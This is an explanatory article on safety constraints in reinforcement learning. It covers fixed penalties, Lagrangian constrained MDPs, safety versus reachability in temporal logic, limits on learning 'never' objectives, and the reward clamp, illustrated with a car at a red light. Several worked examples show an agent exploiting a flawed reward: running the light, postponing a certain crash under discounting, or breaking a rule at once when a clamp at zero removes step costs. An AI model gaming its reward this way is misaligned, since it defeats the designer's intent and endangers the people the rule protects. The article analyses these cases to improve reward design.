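# Penalty design and reward clamping for safety constraints in reinforcement learning

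## Background: rewards, returns and safety rules

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the designer decides what earns it. Most designers also want the agent to follow a safety rule, such as not hitting people in a factory or not running red lights. One way to teach such a rule is to penalise the agent for breaking it. The penalty can be a single negative reward at the violation, meaning the first step at which the agent breaks the rule, or it can last longer. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a lasting penalty called a reward clamp. The clamp replaces every reward from the violation onward with a fixed value ζ (zeta) of zero or less,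 so the agent cannot earn back the lost reward. Reward clipping, by contrast, limits every reward to a fixed range to stabilise training, whether or not the agent has broken a rule. The range is −1 to +1 in the standard setup that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes.

### The decision problem

The usual mathematical model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action) and a reward function. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates it with a robot that collects empty cans and has a battery that is either high or low. When the battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or go home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of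 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward for that step is −3.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must contain everything about the past that still matters for the future. This requirement affects safety rules that depend on past events. If a car's rewards depend on whether it ran a light five minutes ago, its state has to record that, because the current view of the road doesn't show it.

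A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, when the battery is low, a policy might assign probability 0.7 to searching and 0.3 to recharging. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game of chess or one car journey.

### A car and a red light

Most of what follows uses one small example. A car drives for 20 steps. It receives a reward of 1 for each step it moves and 0 for each step it stands still. At step 8 it reaches a traffic light, which is red during steps 8 to 11. The car can wait for those four steps and then drive on, or it can drive through the red light.

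The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Waiting gives a return of 16 and running the red light gives 20. The reward function has no term for the light, so a competent learner runs it. Better training would not help, because running the light is the best policy for the reward the designer wrote.

By step 8 the car has already collected 7, whatever it does next. What matters for the choice is the reward-to-go, the part of the return still to come, which is 13 if the car drives on and 9 if it waits for green. Usually designers also apply a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, the reward-to-go from that step is

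$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

and the return is the same sum taken from the first step. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a feel for the size of the effect: at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and after 17 steps 0.84.

Discounting keeps the sum finite when an episode has no end. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. Discounting also shortens the agent's horizon. As Murphy points out, a discount factor γ amounts to assuming that the episode has a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step, so with steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. That is short for a car, because the penalty for a crash ten seconds (100 steps) away would be discounted, like any other reward, to about 0.6 per cent of its full value.

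The episode in the red-light example has a known length, so γ can be 1, and the figures of 16 and 20 use this value. Lowering γ does not give waiting the higher return. At γ = 0.9, the reward-to-go at the light is about 7.5 for driving on and 4.0 for waiting.

Nearly every learning algorithm uses two more quantities. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected reward-to-go from state $s$ for an agent that follows policy π. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected reward-to-go if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows π. For the policy that always waits for green, V at step 8 is 9, but Q for moving at once is 13. The difference of 4, which researchers call the advantage of the action, makes a learning agent less likely to wait. The agent has to estimate these numbers from experience, for instance by averaging the rewards-to-go that followed each state in earlier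 episodes.

### The rule inside the reward

Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Anyone who accepts this will put safety rules into the reward too, for example by subtracting a penalty when a car crosses the stop line at a red light.

The can-collecting robot already works this way, since it receives a reward of −3 when its battery runs flat. Suppose that searching on a low battery drains it one time in ten and otherwise collects two cans on average. The expected reward for that step is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, which is still positive. Whether the robot takes the risk depends on the size of the penalty relative to the reward for the cans and to what the robot could earn after a recharge, so the designer has to choose the penalty correctly in advance.

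OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for safety research, with a driving example of how a fixed penalty can fail. A car earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the designer fixes the fine before training and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei add that the agent may fail to learn anything if the penalty is too severe. Their main objection is that no formula converts the desired level of safety into the right penalty before training starts, so the designer has to find it by trial and error, retraining with each new value.

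Finding the right penalty coefficient can take many training runs. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give an example from outside reinforcement learning, where at least half of a neural network's weights had to be zero by the end of training. The penalty approach needed seven full training runs, two to bracket the right coefficient and five to narrow it down. Coefficients are hard to choose partly because they only weigh one quantity against another, often in different units, and a value that suits one task may fail on the next.

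### The rule beside the reward

The alternative is to leave the reward alone and state the rule separately, as a limit. The standard model for this is the constrained MDP, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, take from earlier work by Altman. It adds to the MDP one or more cost functions, which assign a cost to each step much as the reward function assigns a reward, and a limit for each. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost, with the same discounting. The problem is then

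$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

A policy that goes over the limit $d$ is out of the running however much reward it collects.

For the car, let the cost be 1 when it crosses on red and 0 otherwise. If it runs the light with probability $p$, its expected return is 16 + 4$p$ and its expected cost is $p$. With a limit of zero on expected cost, the best permitted policy is to wait every time, which gives an expected return of 16. With a limit of 0.25, the best permitted policy is to run the light on one trip in four, which gives 17. Limits above zero are normal where some accidents are unavoidable, though nobody would want this one for traffic lights. In OpenAI's version of the driving problem, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the fine that achieves it is found during training.

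Algorithms can find a suitable penalty with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ (lambda) that changes during training. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on per-state safety limits, describes it as the most widely used method for such problems. The agent trains on the ordinary reward minus the weighted cost, $R - \lambda C$ (*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, 2026). Meanwhile, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit, raising λ when the cost is over the limit and lowering it, though never below zero, when the cost is under.

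We can follow this by hand in the car example. We set the limit at 0.25 and change λ after each round of training by 0.6 times the gap between the measured cost and the limit. We also make the generous assumption that the agent finds the best policy for the current λ in every round.

1. λ starts at 0. The car runs the light, the cost is 1, and λ rises by 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.
2. The same thing happens in each of the next eight rounds, which brings λ to 4.05. Running the light gains 4 and now costs 4.05, so the car waits.
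3. The cost is now 0, below the limit, and λ falls by 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 to 3.90. Running the light pays again. The car runs it, and λ jumps to 4.35.
4. Three rounds of waiting bring λ back down to 3.90, and the cycle repeats.

From then on, the car runs the light in one round out of four. The average over rounds matches the limit exactly, but the policy in any single round either breaks the limit or is more careful than necessary. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, a theorem shows that the method converges to the best permitted policy with unlimited data. In this toy version, only the average over rounds converges to that policy.

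No fixed penalty would have singled out the policy worth 17. With a penalty below 4 the car always runs the light, with one above 4 it never does, and at exactly 4 all mixtures of the two tie. Ramirez and colleagues prove that in another problem even a tie doesn't help. They minimise cos $x$ for $x$ between 0 and π/2, while requiring sin $x$ to stay below some level between 0 and 1. If sin $x$ is added to the objective with a fixed weight below 1, the minimum is the same as it would be without the requirement. A weight above 1 pushes sin $x$ to zero, which satisfies the requirement but makes cos $x$ larger than necessary. At a weight of exactly 1, only these two extremes are minima, and the correct answer lies between them. A Lagrange multiplier does find that answer, provided its update has enough damping.

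The difference between the two formulations matters less than it might seem for a rule that allows no violations, because both can lead to the same behaviour. The needlessly strict answer in that example, sin $x$ = 0, is the right answer if the permitted level is zero. With a limit of zero, the multiplier λ can also only rise or stay the same, because a measured cost cannot be negative, so the method becomes an automatic search for a large enough penalty. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for systems without randomness and under mild conditions, there is always a finite penalty large enough that the best policy under the penalised reward is also the best of the safe policies.

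Constraints and penalties still differ in what the designer has to write down. Moving a limit from 0 to 0.01 is a visible change to the specification, whereas lowering a penalty by a tenth looks like routine tuning and may relax the rule just as much. Ramirez and colleagues emphasize this difference, which is probably their most useful point for anyone auditing a system. They think a penalty may well be the better choice for a soft preference, such as a smoother ride, and they concede that a system that meets a limit on its training data may not meet it on new data.

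Constrained MDPs also have a weakness, because the standard limit applies to an average. If each red light run has a cost of 1, an expected-cost limit of 0.01 per trip allows a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day to run 100 red lights a day. Ray and colleagues list tighter limits from the literature: a cap on the probability that the total cost passes some threshold, a cap on the average cost of the worst cases, and a separate cap for every state. The usual method is poorly suited to per-state caps because its single multiplier applies the same penalty weight in every state.

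Someone also has to write the cost function, and a gap in it can produce an unsafe agent as easily as a bad reward can. Ray and colleagues respond to this objection with a conjecture that prohibitions, at least, should carry over from one job to another, since "do not strike a human" applies whatever a robot is building. This is plausible, but someone still has to get the first cost function right.

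A separate limit does not remove penalties either, because in each round an agent that trains with a Lagrange multiplier maximises a reward that includes a penalty. At λ = 3.90, the car runs the light just as it would if a designer had chosen 3.90 by hand.

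## How safety objectives differ from reachability objectives

Penalties and cost limits both add up numbers over an episode. A safety objective instead requires that something bad never happens. If the rule is "never drive through a red light", a car breaks it by running a single light, and careful driving afterwards can't undo the violation on that trip. "Get to the station" is a reachability objective, which only requires the car to reach the station once. The objective remains fulfilled even if the car then drives away.

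### What a finite history can settle

The formal definitions come from work on the correctness of computer programs. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such runs, the acceptable ones. A property is a safety property if every unacceptable run goes wrong at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can make it acceptable again. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls the history up to that point a bad prefix. In symbols, for a property $P$ and a run σ,

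$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists k \;\; \forall \rho: \; \sigma[1..k]\cdot\rho \notin P,$$

where σ[1..k] is the first $k$ states of the run and ρ is any continuation. So a finite history can refute a safety objective. A finite history can also confirm a reachability objective, because once the car has arrived, every continuation counts as a success.

When an episode has no fixed end, an agent's behavior so far doesn't prove that it will meet a safety objective or fail a reachability objective. A car that has gone ten years without running a red light may still run one, and a car that hasn't arrived yet may still arrive. If the episode has a known length, both outcomes are known by the end, but the agent can fail a safety objective or meet a reachability objective earlier.

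Alpern and Schneider pair safety with liveness. A liveness property is one that no finite history can rule out, because the good thing can always still happen. Reachability objectives are liveness properties that a finite history can confirm. Not all liveness properties can be confirmed this way. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples requires a program to make progress infinitely often, which no finite history can confirm or refute. A reachability objective with a deadline is no longer a liveness property, because "arrive within 20 steps" has a bad prefix, namely 20 steps without an arrival.

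"Can still happen" has a weak meaning here, because the definition considers every sequence of states one could write down, including sequences the car could never produce. Under this definition, a car with an empty tank in the desert has not yet failed the objective "get to the station", and a car skidding towards a red light has not yet broken the rule about red lights.

Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Real tasks usually combine the two. For example, "get to the station without running a red light on the way" has a safety part (not crossing on red before arrival) and a liveness part (arriving). A car that never leaves the garage satisfies the safety part, so designers rarely give an agent a safety objective on its own.

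### Always, eventually and the until-free test

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a notation for such requirements. G φ ("always φ") means that φ holds at every step, and F φ ("eventually φ") means that φ holds at some step. The red-light rule is G ¬(red ∧ crossing), where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The trip to the station is F station. "Always safe" is false exactly when "eventually unsafe" is true.

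Adalat and Belardinelli derive F and G from two other operators, until and release. The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") requires ψ to hold at some point and φ to hold at every step before that. The formula φ R ψ ("φ releases ψ") requires ψ to hold up to and including the first step at which φ holds, or forever if φ never does. F φ is "true until φ". G φ is "false releases φ", and since "false" never holds, φ must hold at every step.

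Until requires something to happen and release does not, so a program can test for a safety objective using the formula alone. It first rewrites the formula in negation normal form, where "not" stands only in front of basic statements such as "red". If the result contains no until, the formula is a safety objective. It may contain basic statements and their negations, "and", "or", "next" and release. The red-light rule passes because it becomes G(¬red ∨ ¬crossing), where ∨ means "or". Without the rewriting, the test would wrongly pass ¬G ¬station, which means F station. Moving the negation inwards turns the release inside G into an until.

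The test can miss a safety objective. Suppose a car must keep its lights on until it leaves a tunnel, or forever if it never leaves. This is a safety objective because switching the lights off inside the tunnel violates the rule permanently. The formula (lights U exit) ∨ G lights expresses the rule but fails the test because it contains an until (U). The equivalent formula exit R (lights ∨ exit) passes. The choice of formula matters in practice because Adalat and Belardinelli's monitor, the small state machine that assigns the rewards, clamps them only for formulas it classifies as safety objectives.

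### Running minimum and running maximum

So far a statement has been either true or false at each step. Adalat and Belardinelli also use a graded version, in which every statement has a value between 0 and 1. "Not" turns $x$ into 1 − $x$, "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger. G requires something at every step, like a long chain of "and", so its value is the minimum so far. F works like a long chain of "or", and its value is the maximum so far. (One sentence in their paper has the two swapped, but the construction of the monitor has them this way round.)

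One of their test environments is Cartpole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The value of "balanced" is 1 when the pole is vertical and falls to 0 at a tilt of 0.209 radians, about 12 degrees. Suppose the pole tilts by 0.021, then 0.167, then 0.042 radians:

| Step | Balanced | G balanced (minimum so far) | F balanced (maximum so far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
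| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The recovery at step 3 does not raise G, which would stay at 0.2 even if the pole stood perfectly upright for the next thousand steps. F keeps the highest value so far, so it stays at the 0.9 from step 1 despite the wobble at step 2, and would stay there even if the pole fell.

The true-or-false version of G would have shown no violation here, since the tilt never reached the limit. The graded version keeps the near miss in the score for the rest of the episode, which gives the agent a warning before a violation. However, from step 2 on, balancing at 0.8 and balancing at 0.3 both score 0.2, so this part of the reward no longer encourages the agent to tilt less than it did at its worst moment.

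### Why a sum of rewards expresses neither

The sum ranks the trace 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 above a steady 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, by 1.9 to 1.8, because two good steps make up for the bad one. The minimum ranks the steady trace higher, by 0.6 to 0.2. Sums also misrank traces for reachability. An agent that fully reaches its goal once, with the trace 1, 0, 0, has a sum of 1, less than the 1.8 of an agent that stays at 0.6 and never reaches it.

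In this example, a large enough penalty for the bad step makes the total reward higher for safe behavior than for unsafe behavior. But discounting causes a problem that a larger penalty does not always solve. Like any other reward, a penalty at step $T$ is discounted to $\gamma^T$ of its size, so the agent gains by delaying a violation even if it cannot avoid it.

Suppose a car must choose between two routes that are equally good apart from the risk of an accident. The short route has a 50 per cent chance of an accident at step 10, while the long route leads to a certain accident at step 100. With γ = 0.99 and a fine of 1, the expected discounted fine is 0.5 × 0.904 = 0.45 on the short route and 0.37 on the long one, so the agent takes the long route even though it is certain to crash. Raising the fine to a million multiplies both figures by a million and does not change the choice.

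Discounting also lets a small early gain outweigh a late violation. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and a car's brakes will fail in 400 steps unless they are serviced now. The service takes five steps, during which the car forgoes a reward of 1 per step, so it lowers the discounted return by about 4.9. A penalty of 100 for brake failure lowers it by only about 1.8, so the agent skips the service. A larger penalty does help here, but it has to exceed 273, or about 15,200 if the brakes last 800 steps.

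Massiani and colleagues define the discounted risk of a policy, which clarifies the difference between the two examples. In a system without randomness, this risk is $\gamma^T$ if the policy first fails at step $T$ and exactly 0 if it never fails. Zero risk therefore means safety, and discounting distorts only the ranking of policies that do fail. Their proof that some finite penalty is large enough applies when the agent starts from a state in which it can avoid failure altogether. This is possible for the car with worn brakes but not on either of the two routes.

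A better reward function does not solve the problem in general if the designer must choose it before knowing the transition probabilities, as is normal in reinforcement learning. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that this holds for any discount factor below 1, even if the reward depends on the whole history. For some transition probabilities, the policy with the highest expected return will not be the one most likely to reach the goal. In the paper's counterexample, one action leads to the goal immediately but has a small chance of missing it permanently, while another always reaches it after a very long wait. If the wait is long enough, discounting leaves the certain arrival with almost no value, so the agent chooses the risky action. Alur, Bansal and colleagues note that the proof is easy to adapt to safety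 objectives.

### Averages and memory

Alur and colleagues also show that both kinds of objective can be expressed as rewards if the agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited run instead of a discounted sum. For a safety objective, the reward is 1 at every step until the violation and 0 at every step after it. The long-run average is then 1 if the run has no violation and 0 if it has one, however late the violation comes, so the expected average equals the probability of never breaking the rule. These rewards are a simple reward clamp with ζ = 0. For a reachability objective, the reward is 0 until arrival and 1 afterwards.

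The reward has to depend on whether a violation has already happened. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that average rewards fail without this dependence on history, using the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current move, a car that never visits the station has the same long-run average as one that visits it once, because a single step has no effect on an infinite average. Likewise, a car that runs one red light and then drives perfectly forever would have the same average as a car that never ran one, however large the penalty.

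The same paper shows that a finite memory is enough to translate every objective in a large class called ω-regular, which includes all of LTL, to average reward. This settled a question that Alur and colleagues had left open. The reward may depend on the environment's states and actions but not on its transition probabilities, so the designer doesn't need to know those probabilities.

### What an agent can learn about "never"

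An agent may be unable to learn to meet an objective even if the objective can be written as a reward. Theorists often ask that a learning algorithm be probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that in any environment, after a number of samples that can be stated in advance, it finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. Such algorithms exist for discounted rewards. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL objective allows such a guarantee, with a number of samples that grows only polynomially, if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has met the objective. "Never" and "eventually" objectives without a time limit do not meet this condition.

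A small example shows why. An agent in a waiting state has two buttons. Each time it presses one of them, it moves to a good state with probability $p$, and each time it presses the other, it moves to a bad state with probability $p$. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which button is which, and until it has seen one of these moves it can only guess. After $N$ presses, the chance that it has still seen nothing is $(1-p)^N$. From this the authors derive a minimum number of samples:

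$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For 90 per cent confidence (δ = 0.1), that is about 1,600 presses if $p$ is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know $p$, no number of presses fixed in advance is enough. The same argument applies to "eventually reach the good state" and "never reach the bad state". When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on this example with values of $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001, the number of samples needed rose steeply as $p$ fell.

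Alur and colleagues independently reached the same negative result for safety objectives, which they attribute to a lack of robustness. Suppose a car can drive forever on either of two roads, one with no risk of an accident and one with a one-in-a-million risk per step. It will never crash on the first road but is certain to crash eventually on the second, even though it has a 99 per cent chance of driving 10,000 steps there without an accident. A policy that is perfectly safe in the agent's model can therefore be certain to fail in reality if the model's probabilities are off by one in a million.

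Discounted returns are robust against such errors. At γ = 0.99, the second road lowers the agent's expected return by only about 0.0001 of the fine, so confusing the two roads hardly changes the return. This is because discounting gives accidents in the distant future almost no weight, which is also why late violations are penalized so little. A designer who wants to rule out violations at any time has to give up this property, which the guarantees of discounted learning depend on.

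The impossibility result does not apply when the objective covers only an episode of fixed length, such as the car's 20-step trip, because 20 steps are enough to determine whether the car met it. The result applies when someone trains an agent on a finite number of samples and then claims that it will never break the rule. Yang and colleagues list other ways around the result, such as knowing the smallest transition probability in the environment, or accepting whatever error bound the algorithm can give, though it may not give one.

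Later work has mostly used these workarounds or settled for weaker guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that an agent can learn optimal policies for all such objectives in the limit, as the number of samples grows to infinity. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) also aims for optimality in the limit, for reachability objectives. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that samples alone cannot certify that an agent will reach its goal with probability 1. If a lower bound on the transition probabilities is known, an algorithm can learn a certificate that others can check, based on the expected time to reach the goal. The paper leaves objectives that combine reaching a goal with avoiding a hazard to future work. For safety, *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic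 Distributions* (2026) derives guarantees over an unlimited horizon from sampled data. These guarantees are available only where a suitable barrier function exists, meaning a function of the state that separates the safe region from the unsafe one.

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, take another approach, in which the agent learns over a single lifetime without resets to a starting state. They prove that it converges to an optimal policy if every state remains reachable from every other. The result is restricted to absolute liveness objectives, which no finite history can spoil. "Eventually reach the station" qualifies, but "never run a red light" doesn't, because a single violation breaks it permanently. The nearest objective that does qualify is F G safe, meaning "from some point on, always safe",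 which permits any finite number of violations first. This is a much weaker requirement, but it may be realistic for an agent that has to learn by trial and error without resets.

### "Reachability analysis" means safety analysis

The term "reachability" can be confusing here because control engineers also use it for safety problems. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis can find the states from which a system can get to a given set, but safe reinforcement learning mainly uses it to find the states from which the system can stay out of a set of failures forever. Massiani and colleagues call the largest set of such states the viability kernel. A state outside it that is not yet a failure is an irrecoverable state.

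The method assigns each state the smallest distance to failure that will occur from then on under the best possible control. For example, a car that drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. At 50 metres from the wall, the car can at best stop with 10 metres to spare, so the value of its state is 10. At 30 metres, it will hit the wall whatever the driver does. The present distance is positive in both cases, but the minimum over the future is positive only in the first. This value is the graded G again, computed over the future instead of the past.

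Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same calculation with the sign reversed, as the largest future value of a safety loss that is 0 in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. The classical method needs a known system without randomness, and the computation becomes impractical when the state has many dimensions. For random environments they replace the worst loss with the probability φ(s) that a violation will occur at or after state $s$. It obeys the rule

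$$\varphi(s) = \max\{\mathbb{1}[s \text{ is a violation}],\; \mathbb{E}\,\varphi(s')\},$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ is the next state. The rule contains no discount factor, so a violation in a thousand steps counts as much as one in ten.

An agent that minimises only its worst future loss has the same weakness as the running minimum in Cartpole. Its score stays the same if it drives more safely without changing the worst moment. Ganai and colleagues point out that it can also commit any number of smaller violations without raising that loss. In states where the agent cannot avoid a violation, their method therefore uses a discounted sum of costs, because the size and number of violations still matter there and the sum depends on both.

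## Clamping the reward after a violation

When rewards are summed over an episode, an agent can offset one violation with many good steps, unless the violation changes the rewards that follow. With the reward clamp, Adalat and Belardinelli's monitor outputs only ζ from the violation until the episode ends, whatever the agent achieves.

### How the monitor computes the reward

The designer gives the monitor a list of formulas, each with a weight. The list for Cartpole has two entries. F G reach_goal, with weight 2, asks the cart to end up at a goal position and stay there. G balanced, with weight 4, asks the pole to stay upright throughout. For each formula the monitor keeps a few stored numbers, called registers. It then does the following after every action:

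1. It reads the new state and gives each basic statement, such as "balanced", a value between 0 and 1.
2. It updates the registers. For G balanced it keeps the running minimum. For F G reach_goal it needs only the latest value.
3. It checks whether any safety formula has dropped to 0, which counts as a violation.
4. If no safety formula has, it multiplies each formula's value by its weight and outputs the sum. Otherwise it outputs ζ.

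Suppose the cart is halfway to its goal, so that reach_goal is 0.5, and the worst balance so far is 0.2. The reward is 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. If the pole then tilts beyond 0.209 radians, the minimum drops to 0 and the reward becomes ζ, even if the cart is exactly where it should be. In symbols, with $v_k(t)$ for the value of formula $k$ at step $t$ and $\rho_k$ for its weight,

$$r_t = \begin{cases} \zeta & \text{if a violation occurred at some step } i \le t,\\ \sum_k \rho_k\, v_k(t) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

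The clamp covers the violating step itself, so the agent earns nothing for the move that broke the rule. It has no effect before a violation, however close the agent comes to one. A pole at 0.208 radians has a very low balance value, about 0.005, but it is not in violation, so the agent still earns the reward for the cart's position.

### The red light with a penalty and with a clamp

In the red-light example, where waiting returns 16 and running the light returns 20, a one-off penalty has to exceed 4 to make waiting the better choice. With a penalty of 3, running the light still returns 17. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, states the general condition for language-model agents that lose a fixed amount if their execution history contains any violation. The penalty has to exceed the best return with a violation minus the best return without one, which here is 20 − 16.

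With a clamp, the car keeps the 7 it earned before the light and then receives ζ for each of the remaining 13 steps, so its return is 7 + 13ζ. This return is 7 at ζ = 0 and −6 at ζ = −1, both far below 16.

The designer could set the clamp without knowing that running the light gains 4. If each step of driving earned 100 instead of 1, the one-off penalty would have to exceed 400, but a clamp at ζ = 0 would still work, because the agent would earn 700 for running the light and 1,600 for waiting. The clamp takes away whatever the agent could still have earned, so the penalty it imposes grows with the rewards and shrinks as the episode runs out. If the light instead turns red at step 19 and stays red, waiting earns 18, because the car loses its last two steps of driving. The table compares the two situations.

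| Penalty | Red at steps 8–11: wait | Red at steps 8–11: run | Red from step 19: wait | Red from step 19: run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| One-off, 3 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 17 |
| One-off, 4 | 16 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| Clamp, ζ = 0 | 16 | 7 | 18 | 18 |
| Clamp, ζ = −1 | 16 | −6 | 18 | 16 |

A one-off penalty of 3 deters the violation at the late light but not at the early one. The clamp at ζ = 0 deters it at the early light, but at the late one the car is indifferent, because it earns nothing more whether it waits to the end or commits the violation. Only the clamp at ζ = −1 makes waiting strictly better at both lights.

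### What the clamp secures

If a violation leaves $N$ steps in the episode, counting the violating step, the reward-to-go from that step is

$$\zeta\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{N-1}) \le 0.$$

This holds in any environment and whatever the agent does next, but the clamp guarantees nothing more. Adalat and Belardinelli present the clamp as a way to stop an agent from getting back to a positive return once it has acted unsafely, using the example of a self-driving car at a red light. However, the clamp doesn't change earlier rewards, so the return can still be positive. In the example above, the car that runs the light at step 8 under ζ = 0 finishes with a return of 7.

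A negative enough ζ would bring the whole return down to zero. At step 8 that takes a ζ of about −0.54, at step 19 it takes −9, and at step 20 it takes −19. No moderate value does it for all steps. Fortunately the designer doesn't need this, because the 7 already earned is the same whichever way the car decides. The comparison that matters is between the reward-to-go after a violation and $W$, the best reward-to-go the agent can get without one. With no discounting, the clamp makes a certain violation the worse choice exactly when

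$$\zeta N < W.$$

At the early light, $W$ is 9 and $N$ is 13, so ζ = 0 is easily low enough. At the late light, $W$ is 0, so ζ has to be negative.

### When ζ = 0 rewards a violation

$W$ can also be negative. Designers often give the agent a small negative reward at each step so that it finishes quickly. For example, a delivery robot might receive −1 per step for 20 steps and +10 on arrival at the last step. Without a violation, its total reward is −20 + 10 = −10. If it breaks a safety rule at the first step under ζ = 0, the negative step rewards stop and its total is 0. A competent learner would therefore break the rule at once.

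Over a fixed 20 steps, the clamped run's return of 20ζ must be less than the clean run's return of −10, so ζ must be below −0.5. Discounting makes the requirement stricter here, because the reward for arrival comes last and loses most of its value. At γ = 0.9, the clean run's return is about −7.4 and the clamped run's is about 8.8ζ, so ζ must be below about −0.85.

A safe rule of thumb is to set ζ below the lowest reward a rule-abiding agent can receive in any single step, so that every clamped step is worse than the step it replaces. For the robot, this means a ζ below −1, which is stricter than necessary but doesn't require knowing how long a delivery takes. The rule assumes that the violation doesn't shorten the episode, since an agent that can end the episode early avoids the remaining steps at ζ.

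Adalat and Belardinelli set no such condition. They require only that ζ be zero or less, and describe 0 or a negative constant as typical, although eight of their twelve test tasks include a cost of 1 per step. In some of these tasks, the problem doesn't show because compliance earns a large reward. In Island Navigation, where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into water, staying dry has a weight of 100, so a dry step earns at least 99 after the step cost and a drop to 0 is a large loss.

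The formulas for Frozen Lake show how easily that protection can be lost. The agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and the paper gives "never fall into a hole" a weight of −10. Taken literally, the agent loses 10 points for every step on which it has *not* fallen, plus 1 for the step itself, and falling into the nearest hole is the quickest way to stop the losses. The sign is probably a mistake, since the text describes the formula as a penalty for falling and the agents did learn the task. The −10 would be correct for a formula that is true when the agent falls. With a clamp in place, though, a designer who makes this mistake gives the agent a reason to violate the rule as soon as possible.

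### One broken rule overrides every other objective

With a single safety formula and ζ = 0, the clamp changes nothing, because the running minimum of G balanced stays at 0 after a violation. When the monitor combines several formulas, a violation of any safety rule replaces the entire sum with ζ, including the rewards for goals unrelated to the broken rule. Adalat and Belardinelli describe this as a veto and argue that earlier work on rewards from temporal logic overlooked it.

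Earlier monitors had lasting penalties. In *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues let the designer attach four rewards to a formula. The agent receives one at each step, depending on whether the formula is temporarily true, temporarily false, permanently true or permanently false. Once the formula is permanently false, the agent receives the corresponding reward, $f$, at every step from then on, but the monitor adds it to the rewards from other formulas.

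In the red-light example, a car that runs the light would receive 1 + $f$ for each later step of driving, for a return of 7 + 13(1 + $f$). Waiting is better once $f$ is below about −0.31. At $f$ = −1 the return is 7, the same as under a clamp at ζ = 0. If driving earned 100 per step, $f$ would have to be below about −31. A lasting penalty that the monitor adds to other rewards must be tuned against them, just like a one-off penalty, and the veto removes much of that tuning.

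The older monitor is better at detecting violations. It uses an automaton whose states track everything relevant in the history, so it can detect when any formula has become permanently false. De Giacomo and colleagues use it for a grid in which an agent must stay off a cliff until it reaches a goal. Because that formula contains an "until" operator, the test that triggers the clamp would not classify it as a safety objective, even though stepping off the cliff makes it permanently false. A designer could use the automaton to detect the violation and the veto to set the reward.

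Clamping also has drawbacks. The same ζ applies to every rule, so scraping a kerb and hitting a pedestrian have the same consequence. A second violation adds no further penalty, which affects how the agent behaves after the clamp takes effect.

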